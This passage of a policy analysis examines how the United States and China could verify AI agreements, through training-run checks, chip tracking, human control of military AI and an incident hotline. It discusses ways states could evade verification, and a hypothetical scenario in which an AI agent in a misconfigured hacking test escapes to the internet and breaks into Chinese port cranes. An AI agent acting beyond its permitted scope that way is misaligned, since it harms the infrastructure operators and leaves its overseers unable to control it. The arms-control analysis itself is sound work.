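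The repeat would expose the developer's most valuable secrets, so it would have to take place somewhere that neither side could exploit. Baker and colleagues propose a "trusted cluster", and the Oxford report proposes a similar neutral data center. In RAND's version, inspectors would supply and guard the computers so they could trust the results. The developer's side would control the space around the computers and everything that left it, so that little more than "match" or "no match" got out.

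A trusted cluster is meant to provide the kind of inspection Coe and Vaynman described, one that reveals cheating and nothing else. In 2025 both reports still listed it as future work.

Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, reduce the work of checking by combining quick tests of a model's behavior with occasional repeats. They tried this on models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters. They designed the method to make machine learning research easier to reproduce, not to catch a government determined to hide a weapons program.

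Proof-of-learning checks have a serious weakness, which is that training records can be forged. *SciCheck* (2026), a framework for checking scientific training runs, cites research showing that an adversary can construct records that pass these checks with less computation than honest training requires. Inspectors could run further tests to spot forged records, but Baker and colleagues list developing those tests as an open problem.

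### Asking the people who did the work

Frontier training runs involve hundreds of people. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4 (excluding Microsoft staff), 529 to Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. An agreement could let inspectors interview these people on a fixed list of subjects. It could also let employees read some of what their employer had declared, meet inspectors regularly in person, and collect a reward for reporting a violation.

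Verification through whistleblowers needs no new technology. It would also protect the technical methods, since a state that wanted to tamper with chips or sensors would usually need several accomplices, any of whom could report it. But the state could restrict the secret to a few loyal people and watch them closely. An engineer in either country who told a foreign inspector about a secret government project could also be prosecuted, so both governments would have to exempt such reports from their secrecy laws.

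As AI takes over more research, fewer people will know what a developer is training, although data centers will probably still need builders and maintenance crews. Intelligence agencies can look for violations without the other country's permission, but their findings are harder for third countries to check, and a government may not want to reveal how it got them.

### One training run, from chip count to final report

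Suppose the United States and China have banned training runs of 10²⁶ operations or more, and a developer in one of the two countries declares a run of 8 × 10²⁵. Its data center has 30,000 H100s. Under the earlier assumptions, the run takes 2.3 million chip-days, or about 23,000 chips for 100 days. The developer uses the other 7,000 chips to answer customers' questions.

1. Before the run, inspectors check a sample of the serial numbers and install cameras, a power meter and a network recorder. The developer declares its plan and hands over a hash of the code.
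2. During the run, the developer saves a checkpoint every hour, 2,400 in all. It gives the inspectors a hash of each one immediately, so that it can't rewrite the record later.
3. After the run, the inspectors choose 60 of the hourly stretches at random, and the trusted cluster repeats them. If the developer has falsified 5% of the stretches, there is a better than 95% chance that the sample includes at least one of those.
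4. The inspectors compare the declared work with the power readings. They look for jobs that took longer than they should have, or chips that used more power than the declared work required.
5. If the agreement calls for safety tests, the trusted cluster runs them on the finished model. Inspectors then interview some of the staff.

Repeating 60 stretches takes 2.5% of the original run's compute. A trusted cluster with 580 H100s could do it in 100 days. At $30,000 each, those chips would cost about $17 million.

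A 5% error in the power readings would leave 150,000 of the site's 3 million available chip-days unaccounted for, enough for a hidden run of about 5 × 10²⁴ operations. That is a twentieth of the 10²⁶ limit, and the total would have stayed below the limit even if the developer had added the hidden run to the declared one. At the largest known data center, the same error over 100 days would be enough for two and a half banned runs.

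The final report could fit on a page. It would state that the chip count was right, that the repeated stretches matched the record, that no more than 150,000 chip-days were unexplained, and that the interviews produced no contradictions. It would contain no weights, code or training data. It would not establish whether the country had a secret data center elsewhere, which is a matter for the registry and the intelligence agencies.

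Baker and colleagues suggest that if the inspectors found a discrepancy, they could ask for an explanation, investigate more closely, and then demand a temporary pause at the site before announcing any violation.

### How much do extra layers help?

If three verification layers each miss 40% of violations and their failures are unrelated, all three will miss the same violation only 6.4% of the time (0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.064). Together they would detect about 94% of violations, compared with 60% for a single layer. In the earlier worked example, that increase would lower the confidence a state needs in its rival's compliance from about 33% to about 3%.

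But a cheater may be able to defeat all three layers by moving the run to an unregistered site that has no sensors and whose staff the inspectors have never met. Suppose this happens in 30% of violations, and each layer independently misses one in seven of the rest. Each layer alone still misses 40% of all violations, and the three together miss slightly more than 30%, so the two extra layers help very little.

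RAND's layers rely on different kinds of evidence, so a way to cheat one is unlikely to work on the others. A security flaw in Nvidia's chips wouldn't help an engineer lie convincingly in an interview, and even a convincing lie wouldn't change the readings on the inspectors' power meter.

### How long would it take, and what would it cost?

The published estimates are rough, and they assume that governments cooperate and someone pays for the work.

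| Method | Estimated time | Who made the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Inspections to count chips | Could start immediately | Scher and Thiergart |
| Interviews and whistleblower programs | Relatively little preparation | Baker and colleagues |
| Demonstration model of the network recorder | A few months for a small team of engineers | Cankaya and colleagues |
| Devices outside the chips | Perhaps several months of focused work | Harack and colleagues |
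| Secure processors added to existing chips | Under two years to design and test, plus installation | Scher and Thiergart |
| New security features inside chips | Several years before enough chips have them | Harack and colleagues |
| A system for checking rules on data centers | A few years | Harack and colleagues |

The estimate of several months covers only narrow-purpose devices, not a complete system with trained inspectors and a neutral data center. Scher and Thiergart wrote in November 2024 that the vast majority of the methods they examined needed years of research before anyone could use them. No one has yet tried the network recorder and power monitors of 2026 in a working data center that belongs to an uncooperative state.

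Research on verification hardware has received little money. Funders granted $4.1 million in 2024 for research on secure processors that could be added to AI chips, and in 2025 a philanthropic group announced a further $2 million to $10 million for research on hardware mechanisms, according to Baker and colleagues. The chips in the example's trusted cluster would cost more than either sum. Precise power accounting might require a sensor for every AI chip, which would mean making and installing millions of them. One sensor per rack would be cheaper but less accurate.

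Harack and colleagues also estimated which types of agreement countries could verify today and after five years of serious effort.

| Agreement | Verifiable today? | After five years of serious effort? |
|---|---|---|
| Pooling resources for a shared goal | Yes | Yes |
| Sharing knowledge of AI risks | Yes, if the sender accepts the risk of misuse | Yes, with the same condition |
| Detecting and responding to AI emergencies | No | Maybe |
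| Rules on what data centers compute | No | Yes |
| Rules on AI-enabled weapons | To a very limited extent | To a limited extent |

A limit on training runs belongs in the fourth row. If the estimate is right, the United States and China could not verify such a limit now, but they could make it verifiable by starting work before they agree on the limit.

### Who would trust the equipment?

A device that inspectors install in a rival's data center could be designed to spy or to sabotage the chips. If the rival supplies the device, it could be designed to give false readings. Baker and colleagues suggest that both governments agree on a simple, public design, watch the manufacturing, and take apart a random sample of the finished devices.

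Harack and colleagues think the countries could make the devices together in an older type of chip factory, since a meter or network recorder doesn't need the most advanced technology. AI chips do, and nobody can examine the whole structure of one without destroying it. Cankaya and colleagues propose a device that would remove the need for a processor that both sides trust. It would split the light in the cable that carries the hashes, giving the developer a copy of everything the inspector received.

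An international inspectorate might be easier to accept than American or Chinese inspectors, but it would take longer to set up and would lack a major state's intelligence capabilities. The UN's Scientific Advisory Board has written a brief on verifying frontier AI, according to CADE's *Toward trust and oversight in advanced AI*. Beijing, which wants the UN to be the main channel for AI governance, might prefer a UN body to an American one.

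Beijing has already objected to the idea of monitoring features inside American chips. On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoors in the H20, a less powerful chip designed for the Chinese market to comply with export controls. Backdoors are hidden features that would let an outsider get into the chip or control it. The regulator told Nvidia to explain the alleged risks and submit documents. Washington had blocked sales of the H20 in April and reversed that decision in July.

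The regulator noted that American lawmakers had called for tracking features in exported chips. It also claimed that unnamed American experts had revealed that Nvidia's technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely was mature. It published no technical evidence that the H20 contained either feature. CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* quotes Nvidia's denial: "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." In August, Chinese authorities reportedly discouraged companies from buying the H20.

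Beijing may have had commercial motives too, since doubts about Nvidia help Chinese chipmakers. But American lawmakers had proposed tracking chips, and a government has good reason to worry about hardware that reports to a company in a rival country. Washington would surely object if American data centers ran on Huawei chips that did the same.

### Where do American proposals for location checks stand?

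The Chip Security Act, the bill that worried Beijing, is meant to stop chip smuggling, not to verify an agreement with China. Senator Tom Cotton introduced it in May 2025, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, and a bipartisan group of eight lawmakers introduced a House version on 15 May (Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling*, 2025).

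One method the bill allows is to measure how long a chip takes to answer a message. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond. A chip that answers within 10 milliseconds can therefore be no more than 1,000 kilometers away, since the signal has to travel both ways. A smuggler can delay the answer but can't make it arrive sooner than the distance allows.

Location verification shows roughly where a chip is, but not what it is computing. It works only if the chip's key stays secret, because anyone who extracted the key could answer the location check from somewhere else. *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026), a Heritage Foundation commentary, reports that the technique has already been demonstrated on H100s.

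In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, an American trade group whose members include Nvidia, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". In November Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the bill, said that Nvidia's representatives had privately told him "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster had nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

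The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Chip Security Act on 26 March 2026, a week after prosecutors charged a co-founder of Super Micro Computer with diverting Nvidia processors to Chinese buyers (Bloomberg Government, *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case*, 2026). The committee's version would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require a security mechanism and let it choose among several, including location signals and on-site audits. Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026) that the audits would be "periodic" and not necessarily a surprise, so a dishonest owner could prepare for them. Nuclear inspectors use short-notice visits so that sites have less time to prepare.

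CAIS Action Fund, which supports the bill, says the bill forbids kill switches. But the passage the group quotes only bars anyone from interpreting the bill as requiring one, which is unlikely to reassure Beijing.

In July 2026, American lawmakers moved to add the Chip Security Act and two other export-control measures to the annual defense bill. Beijing denounced the measures as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026). The version of the bill that reached Congress in early December includes language from all three, according to *New defence bill pushed in US with fresh China chip restrictions* (Hindustan Times, 2026). Congress had not passed the bill as of 9 December.

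If the bill became law, the US government would learn more about where exported American chips were, but nothing about the chips Huawei makes. The Chinese government would learn nothing about chips in the United States. An arms agreement would require both countries to track their own chips too and let the other side check the results.

### Who doubts that verification can work?

Some hardware security experts doubt that any device can withstand a determined attacker. One told Baker and colleagues that the security community had broken all the dedicated security hardware it had gotten hold of. Baker and colleagues acknowledge this poor record and expect the technical layers to remain open to evasion until researchers make substantial progress. They propose using several layers, keeping the devices simple, and inviting skilled attackers to test them before any government relies on them.

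Scher and Thiergart are doubtful about most technical methods in the near term but hopeful about verification as a whole. They argue that inspectors with enough physical access can often do without advanced technology. But governments may refuse that access. In the INF negotiations, the United States backed away from the unlimited inspections it had proposed.

Delay could also make the finished system less useful. If efficiency triples each year, as assumed earlier, the run that takes 29,000 chips today will take about 1,100 in three years, which is at the lower edge of what RAND's layers can cover. Building the system could take three years, according to the Oxford report.

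Harack and colleagues assume rapid gains in efficiency and believe their proposals would still work if the rules also covered small data centers. But checking small sites would take many more inspectors and devices, and would bring both into businesses that have little to do with frontier AI. Harack and colleagues are also optimistic only if there is political will. Without it, they expect AI computation to "remain largely unverifiable".

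## Can a promise to keep humans in charge of military AI be checked?

Neither the United States nor China can currently tell from outside whether the other is keeping its promises about human control of military AI. Monitoring data centers would not help much, because it could show how a developer trained a model but not whether an officer approved a missile launch. The November 2024 nuclear statement is narrow but fairly clear. The November 2026 Shenzhen understanding covers far more, but neither government has publicly defined its main terms.

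### What do the promises leave undefined?

In Bessent's account, a person must be involved in "major" military operations. The two governments could define "major" by the expected number of deaths, the number of weapons, the kind of target, or the rank of the officer who would normally give the order. An operation would often be major by one of these tests but not by another. A software agent that shut down a city's power grid might kill nobody on the first day. Five hundred drones that each sank one small boat could together amount to a major operation, even if no single strike did.

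"Involved" is just as vague. An officer could be what soldiers call "in the loop", approving each target, or "on the loop", watching the system and stopping it if necessary. An officer could also approve a general plan and let software choose the targets, or only set how confident the software must be before it recommends a strike.

That last arrangement may resemble Israel's in Gaza, where the AI tools Gospel and Lavender recommended targets. Early reports claimed that operators had only seconds to judge Lavender's recommendations. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) says those reports are probably wrong and that Lavender's use reflected the confidence levels Israeli commanders accepted. A commander who sets such a level is involved in every strike that follows, even without looking at any of them.

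The understanding may also cover more than human involvement, since AsiaOne mentions "other safeguards" without naming any. No public account describes a procedure for applying or checking the understanding.

Both promises focus on the moment of decision, but software can shape that decision much earlier. Sun proposes dividing nuclear weapon systems and conflict scenarios into steps and looking for the risks in each. The table does this for a single attack. Its answers are one interpretation of the public wording, since neither government has published its own interpretation.

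| Step | What AI might do | Does the Lima statement require a person? | Does the Shenzhen understanding require a person? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | Discard sensor readings it classifies as false alarms | No | Unclear |
| Choosing targets | Pick them from satellite and radar data | No | Perhaps, if this counts as a "military decision" |
| Preparing options | Rank them and leave some out | No | Perhaps, for the same reason |
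| Deciding to attack | Give the order | Yes, if the weapon is nuclear | Yes, if the operation is "major" |
| After launch | Switch to a different target | No | Not if the promise covers only the launch |

Assessing a warning of attack can matter as much as the decision to use nuclear weapons. In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported five American missile launches, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm. The Lima statement would let a government give Petrov's job to software, and the president would then see only the warnings that the software passed on.

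### Why can't outsiders see who decides?

A weapon usually looks the same whether or not a human must approve its shots. The crew of a Patriot air-defense battery can require an operator's approval for each shot or let the battery fire automatically. The radar, launcher and missiles are the same in both modes, so a satellite photograph can't show which one the crew has chosen. Cold War inspectors, by contrast, could recognize a banned type of missile.

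A government could also let foreign experts examine a drone's code, then install a different version the next day. Militaries already keep some radar settings secret until a war so that opponents can't prepare for them, and they could do the same with an autonomous firing mode.

An opponent would get some clues once fighting began. A drone that maneuvers and attacks after jamming has cut its radio link must be steering itself, and an air-defense battery that responds in half a second probably gives its operator no time to think. But a person may have approved the drone's target before takeoff, or authorized the battery to fire at anything matching a description. The two governments haven't defined human involvement, so it is unclear whether such advance approval counts.

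Nuclear command systems are even harder to examine. The Soviet Union put a system called Perimeter into service in 1985 to pass on launch orders if an attack killed the country's leaders. It was partly automatic, and the last human step was a few officers in a bunker. The public learned of it only in the early 1990s, after the Soviet Union collapsed.

Neither country is likely to open such a system to inspection. An inspector who learned how the software filtered warnings might also learn how to deceive it, and one who traced the path of a launch order would know where to block it. This is an extreme form of the problem Coe and Vaynman described.

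In the earlier worked example, a limit on AI could survive only if each side had at least a one-in-three chance of detecting cheating in time. The chance of detecting a hidden firing mode in peacetime is probably close to zero. A promise of human control would therefore depend mainly on both governments wanting to keep it anyway.

### Does a person's presence amount to control?

In 2003, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft in separate accidents, killing three people, even though human operators were present both times. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, attribute the accidents partly to errors in the system's automated tracking and identification, and partly to human failures and an organizational habit of relying on the automated settings.

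Keeping people in charge can cause accidents as well as prevent them. People may rely too much on a machine, which psychologists call automation bias, or reject its advice when it deserves trust, which is called algorithm aversion. Kahn and her coauthors give the example of the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing all 290 people aboard. They write that the crew rejected a correct output from the ship's combat system.

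Horowitz and Kahn tested how people respond to such advice in an experiment with about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own military or an enemy's. They practiced five times, then did ten test rounds, with 7 or 10 seconds in each to identify a partly hidden aircraft. In most rounds they then received a recommendation and could change their answer. Horowitz and Kahn randomly varied whether the advice supposedly came from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, whether the adviser had finished testing and training, and whether the advice was right.

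People with the least background in AI changed their answers after AI advice about 20% of the time. The rate peaked at 25% among people with somewhat more background, then fell to 16% among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge of AI makes people most likely to rely on it too much. But these figures include cases where the advice was right and changing an answer was sensible, so they measure reliance rather than error. Confidence also mattered, as participants who had failed every practice round switched after AI advice more than 25% of the time, compared with 18% for those with a perfect score.

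Soldiers may do better than the public. In 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 participants of similar age and education from the earlier experiment. In the easier rounds, cadets switched to a wrong AI answer in 3.9% of all trials, including the many where the AI was right, and civilians did so in 9.0%. When the AI was wrong, the estimated rates were 8.3% and 18.2%, after adjusting for differences such as practice scores and background in AI. The cadets had received training in both AI and military decisions, but the study can't show that training caused the difference.

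Both groups also failed to switch to correct advice in about 45% of trials. Kahn and colleagues count this as algorithm aversion, but the figure is hard to interpret. They acknowledge that some participants may have kept their first answer because they were confident in it. Judging by the number of trials, the count also seems to include people whose first answer already matched the advice.

A study that tested 2,015 Israeli military personnel on a close replica of a real AI targeting aid offers stronger evidence of aversion. According to its abstract, quoted by the security expert Schneier (2026) in *AI for Military Support*, they tended to distrust the aid's advice, especially when a strike would cause heavy collateral damage. When the aid explained its recommendations, they distrusted it less and considered the recommendations more thoughtfully.

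There is less evidence about senior officers. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges about using AI for strategic decisions. Their trust depended on technical, operational and oversight considerations. The survey measured attitudes, not what the officers would do in a crisis.

These studies are more reassuring than many critics of military AI would expect, but they may understate automation bias in war. The advice in the aircraft experiments was wrong about half the time, and no military would knowingly use an aid that bad. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found more automation bias when a system was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. An officer who has seen a system make 500 good recommendations in a row may therefore not check the next one carefully.

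Participants in the aircraft experiments also had to give their own answer before seeing the advice. An officer who sees the recommendation first may never form an independent opinion. The experiments also didn't test what happens when software fails to give an alert. That is the error to worry about if AI filters nuclear warnings, because people can't question a warning they never see.

Another difficulty is how much time people have to review each target. According to Kahn and colleagues, twenty people using the American military's Maven Smart System matched the performance of a targeting operation that had needed more than 2,000 staff during the Iraq war. In the 2026 war against Iran, Maven reportedly got information to senior commanders in minutes rather than hours or days. If twenty people working 12-hour shifts had to approve 1,000 targets a day, they could spend about 14 minutes on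 each. With 10,000 targets, they would have less than a minute and a half for each, although a person would still be involved in every strike.

### What could the two militaries show each other?

Published doctrine is the easiest thing to compare. The Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which does not necessarily mean that a person approves each target. The Biden administration's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review was stricter about nuclear weapons. It promised to keep a human in the loop for every action critical to informing or carrying out the president's decision, which went further than the Lima statement two years later.

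A rival can read in published doctrine what a military tells its officers to do, and would notice if the government withdrew or weakened that doctrine. The rival still would not know what secret orders allow or what officers will do when they are losing a war.

Shared definitions would settle what counts as a violation. They wouldn't show whether either country was complying, but without them the two could still dispute whether even perfect evidence showed a violation. In a 2022 paper for UN talks, China listed five features of an "unacceptable" autonomous weapon, one of which was that no person takes part at any point in its mission. Under that definition, a weapon might be acceptable because a soldier switched it on. American officials could agree that humans must be involved but mean something much stricter or much looser. On a related question, Sun suggests using Track 2 talks to discuss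 whether to extend the nuclear principle to other strategic weapons.

A military could also keep decision records that it can't secretly rewrite. Each entry would include the recommendation, what the officer saw, when the officer approved it, and a hash, or digital fingerprint, of the previous entry. Altering one entry would then change every later hash. Once a day, each military would send the other its latest hash. After an accident, a military could show the other side the relevant entries, and the other side could check them against the hashes it had already received.

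Suppose a Chinese drone damaged an American ship. The records might show that an officer had approved the attack, that the officer had approved something else, or that the software had acted alone. They might also show when the officer gave approval. If it came two seconds after the software's recommendation appeared, that would suggest there was little human control. Investigators of the Vincennes disaster used similar records from the ship, which showed the airliner climbing although crew members had reported that it was descending.

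These records have serious limits. A hash proves that nobody changed an entry later, but not that the entry was true to begin with. Software could record an approval nobody gave, and a military could run a second system that keeps no records. The government could also refuse to open its records. Refusal would look suspicious, but a government that had kept its promise might also refuse, to hide how its weapons work.

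Exchanges on testing would let each military learn how the other prepares its officers. Both could insert wrong recommendations into training sessions, count how often officers caught them, and compare methods. This would fit the Political Declaration on military AI, which calls for training that reduces automation bias, though China has declined to sign it. But neither military would want to reveal which mistakes its officers usually miss, since an enemy could try to cause those mistakes. Each would also have to take the other's word that the tested system was the one it would use in war.

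Xiao recommends joint or parallel exercises, particularly on system failures and misinterpretation. In a parallel exercise, the two sides could each work through the same scenario at home and then compare answers. An exercise about a drone that strays across a boundary could show how quickly a person takes control, whom that person calls, and whether the other side assumes an attack. It would not show how officers behave when lives are at stake, and both delegations might only give responses their governments had approved in advance.

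Of these proposals, only the decision records could provide evidence about a particular use of force, and only if the government concerned cooperated. The rest would mostly help each side understand what the promise meant and judge whether the other side took it seriously.

### Is an uncheckable promise worth having?

A promise can change what a military does even if other countries can't check it. Officials may write it into doctrine, and engineers may then have to build an approval step into new weapons. A military lawyer who objects to an autonomous system can cite the promise. These effects would be easier to see in the United States than in China, because Congress and reporters can ask whether the Pentagon is keeping a president's promise.

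The promise also makes a violation more embarrassing to admit. Sun proposes inviting Britain, France and Russia to adopt the nuclear principle, which would add to the embarrassment. Britain and France made a similar commitment with the United States in 2022, so Russia would be the important addition.

The case for the nuclear promise is especially strong because it requires little that leaders don't already want. A president has no obvious reason to let a computer start a nuclear war without permission. Fear of a surprise attack can push a government toward automation, as it did with Perimeter, but even Perimeter's designers kept people in the final step. The Shenzhen understanding is less secure, since autonomous weapons could be most useful in a war over Taiwan.

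The case against such promises is that they may reassure one side while the other cheats. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned an entire class of weapons without a way to verify compliance. The Soviet Union signed it, then secretly expanded its program into one of the largest in history. Even so, the treaty made biological weapons disreputable, and hardly any government has since admitted to having them, though some may have them secretly.

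Making violations damaging to admit also encourages governments to hide accidents. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a Soviet military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Russia's president acknowledged the military's responsibility only in 1992. The incident channel depends on governments admitting accidents. But if an AI-guided weapon fired by itself today, the government responsible could explain that it had not meant to attack only by admitting that it had broken a presidential promise.

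Believing the promise could even make an accident more dangerous. If American commanders trusted that a Chinese officer was always involved in a major operation, they would have more reason to think that a malfunctioning swarm of drones was attacking on orders. The two governments could reduce this danger by agreeing that the promise describes how their systems are meant to work, and that either side may report a failure without the other treating the report as an admission of bad faith.

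## What can the two countries do without verification?

Without verification, the United States and China can cooperate where cheating by one side would do the other little harm. They can warn each other about accidents and share safety methods that would not strengthen an opponent. They can also make promises that each can check from its own territory, as they did about hacking in 2015. The incident channel they agreed to build in September 2026 is the most concrete step so far, but neither government has explained how it will work.

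### What is public about the incident channel?

American officials proposed the channel at the New York talks on 20 September. They left chip export controls out of the proposal, as Stanciuc reported in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026). *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China* (Brown, 2026) still described the proposal as yet to come a week after the presidents had agreed to set up the channel. By 10 November, Bessent was describing a direct line for "serious incidents", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

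A week later, EconoTimes found no public statement of who would staff the line, which incidents would qualify, or what either side should do after an alert. No known statement since the Shenzhen summit has answered those questions.

The most detailed design comes from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American think tank, in Elmgren and Koh's *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*. The paper defines an incident as a single event in which an AI system's malfunction, compromise, misuse or unexpected behavior endangers life or property and calls for an urgent, large-scale response. This is a high threshold, and the OpenAI agent's entry into an Australian government portal in June would probably not have met it, since no one was in danger.

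Beijing may want a different threshold for what counts as an AI emergency. Lonergan (2026) notes in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* that China considers AI a danger to the Communist Party's rule as well as to international security. Beijing might treat a flood of AI-generated rumors about a bank failure as an emergency, while Washington might treat it as ordinary online speech.

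Staffing is difficult too. Asia Society lists nine American agencies and offices with a role in frontier AI, but none is clearly responsible for model evaluation or for talks with China about risk. Elmgren and Koh suggest that the State Department run the American end with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's main contact with frontier developers. China's foreign ministry and internet regulator could run the Chinese end. But this plan leaves out the Treasury and China's trade officials, even though Bessent and He Lifeng lead the Dialogue.

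### A hypothetical alert

Suppose an American company is testing an AI agent's hacking skills on a simulated network. Because someone configured the test wrongly, the agent reaches the internet on a Saturday night and breaks into the computers that control cranes at a Chinese port.

The Chinese port might well notice the intrusion first. Chinese rules in force since November 2025 give operators of critical infrastructure one hour to report serious network incidents, so Beijing could know about it before anyone in Washington. The American company might find it only when an engineer read the logs on Monday. California requires frontier developers to report the most serious incidents to the state, but *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks* (Al-Sayed, 2026) describes federal oversight as light and mostly voluntary. Some recent intrusions became public only because the companies responsible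 reported them.

Once the company had told CAISI, an official would have to decide whether to call Beijing. The official would first need to ask the intelligence agencies whether the intrusion was theirs, and the agencies might not want to answer. The company's lawyers would worry about lawsuits. If the White House insisted on approving the call, the alert could easily take a day.

In the opposite case, with a Chinese agent in an American port, Beijing would probably learn of the problem sooner but take longer to call. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University writes that Chinese officials do not want to talk to the United States until the top leadership has settled on a response, "which may take days if not longer" (quoted in Baptista and Chen, 2026, *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*).

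The American caller would then have to choose what to disclose. Nobody has published a template, so the items below are an illustration.

| Item | Why Beijing would want it | Why Washington might hold it back |
|---|---|---|
| When and where the agent got in | The port can search its logs | It shows how slowly the company noticed |
| Internet addresses and accounts the agent is using | The port can shut it out | American spies might be using the same ones |
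| The software flaw it exploited | Other ports can protect themselves | Chinese hackers could use the flaw against American networks |
| The agent's instructions | They might show that nobody ordered the intrusion | They are the company's trade secrets |
| Whether the agent has stopped | Beijing knows whether to expect more | The company may not be sure |

Beijing would have to decide whether to believe the call, since a government that had ordered the attack could also describe it as an accident. Suppose Chinese officials begin by thinking an accident and an attack equally likely. They expect Washington to report a real accident 80% of the time, and to use a false accident story to cover an attack 40% of the time. After a bare statement that the intrusion was accidental, the probability of an attack falls from 50% to 33%:

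0.4 / (0.4 + 0.8) ≈ 0.33

Now suppose the alert includes the addresses and accounts, so the port can throw the agent out within minutes. An attacker would rarely give those away, because doing so would end the operation. If the chance of that is 5%, the probability of an attack falls to about 6%:

0.05 / (0.05 + 0.8) ≈ 0.06

The most convincing alert is therefore one that would ruin a real attack. Such an alert is also easier to check than a limit on training runs, because the evidence is on the receiver's own computers.

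With the first set of numbers, hearing nothing raises the probability of an attack to 75%, even if the other government is silent only because the company has not yet told it what happened. A channel between governments that cannot see what their own companies are doing could therefore make an accident look more like an attack. Al-Sayed goes further and considers such a channel pointless unless governments also regulate AI companies and hold them accountable. That seems too strong, since a late warning can still help, but the channel would be much more useful if developers had to report incidents to their governments within hours.

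### What earlier hotlines achieved

The United States and the Soviet Union set up their first hotline because messages between them had travelled too slowly during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. Washington needed nearly 12 hours to receive and decode one long message from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. Ruhl (2024), in *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline*, recounts that the Soviet ambassador in Washington depended on a telegraph messenger and hoped the messenger would not stop on the way. The two governments agreed on a direct teletype link in June 1963.

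The hotline between Washington and Moscow proved useful in the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967. After Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the USS Liberty, American carriers sent aircraft toward it. President Lyndon Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow that the planes were going to help the ship and not to join the war. The Soviet navy was nearby and could watch where the planes went.

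Operators at both ends kept the line working by sending test messages around the clock. Elmgren and Koh want the AI channel to carry regular non-emergency exchanges so that it keeps working too. Even if staff had handled only drills and routine notices, they would at least know each other's names. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of workshop slides, distinguishes such continuous sharing from a formal report of one incident.

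A 1971 agreement required the United States and the Soviet Union to notify each other of any accidental or unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon, and of certain planned missile launches. Ruhl proposes an AI version under which the United States and China would also give notice of major training runs and new AI-enabled military systems. Notice of training runs would be much harder to obtain than notice of accidents, because it would show a rival how far a developer had got.

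The Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972 was meant to stop Soviet and American warships from harassing each other, which had sometimes led to collisions. It required captains to keep their distance, banned simulated attacks in which a ship aimed its guns or missile launchers at the other side's ships, and introduced signals for announcing maneuvers. Officers from the two navies met every year to review complaints. Dangerous encounters became less common, and the meetings continued through the hostile early 1980s. The agreement did not limit weapons, and it needed no inspectors because the crew of a harassed ship could see the violation.

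*Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, an IAPS paper by Godek and Elmgren, proposes something similar for AI, a standing body that would define incidents, exchange routine information, set notification procedures and review each incident afterward. The paper models this body on the US-China maritime safety talks and argues that such meetings last when they are regular, narrow and useful to both sides. Beijing cut off those talks for 20 months after Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan, so following their model does not guarantee that the two countries would be talking in a crisis.

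From 1987, Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers in Washington and Moscow added a round-the-clock link for notices required by arms control treaties. Al-Sayed points out that each government was reporting on its own weapons, which it understood, while a government reporting an AI incident would usually be passing on what a company had told it.

### Why did Beijing not take the call?

The United States and China already have a leaders' hotline, set up in 1998, and a defense telephone link, set up in 2008. According to Elmgren and Koh, the Chinese did not answer calls on the leaders' hotline after American bombs hit their embassy in Belgrade in 1999, or after a Chinese fighter and an American surveillance plane collided near Hainan in 2001. A call on the defense link requires 48 hours' notice, which makes the link nearly useless in an AI accident.

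The best-known case is the call Beijing declined after the US shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023. Chinese officials said the balloon was a civilian weather craft blown off course by wind, but Washington did not believe them. Several days later, the Chinese defense ministry said it had declined the call because the shootdown had not created a proper atmosphere for talks.

American officials later suggested that the balloon had been spying but that winds might have pushed it off its intended route. If so, the Chinese account was false about the balloon's purpose and possibly true about its course. An AI incident could also be partly deliberate and partly accidental, for example if a government's hacking tool spread beyond its intended target.

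Beijing has sometimes answered American calls. In October 2020 General Mark Milley, then the top American military officer, learned that China's armed forces feared an American attack, and he called his Chinese counterpart to assure him that none was coming. Ruhl cites this as a case in which the defense link reportedly helped. Beijing had an obvious reason to listen because the call addressed its own fears, and there was no recent insult that a Chinese officer might seem to forgive by answering.

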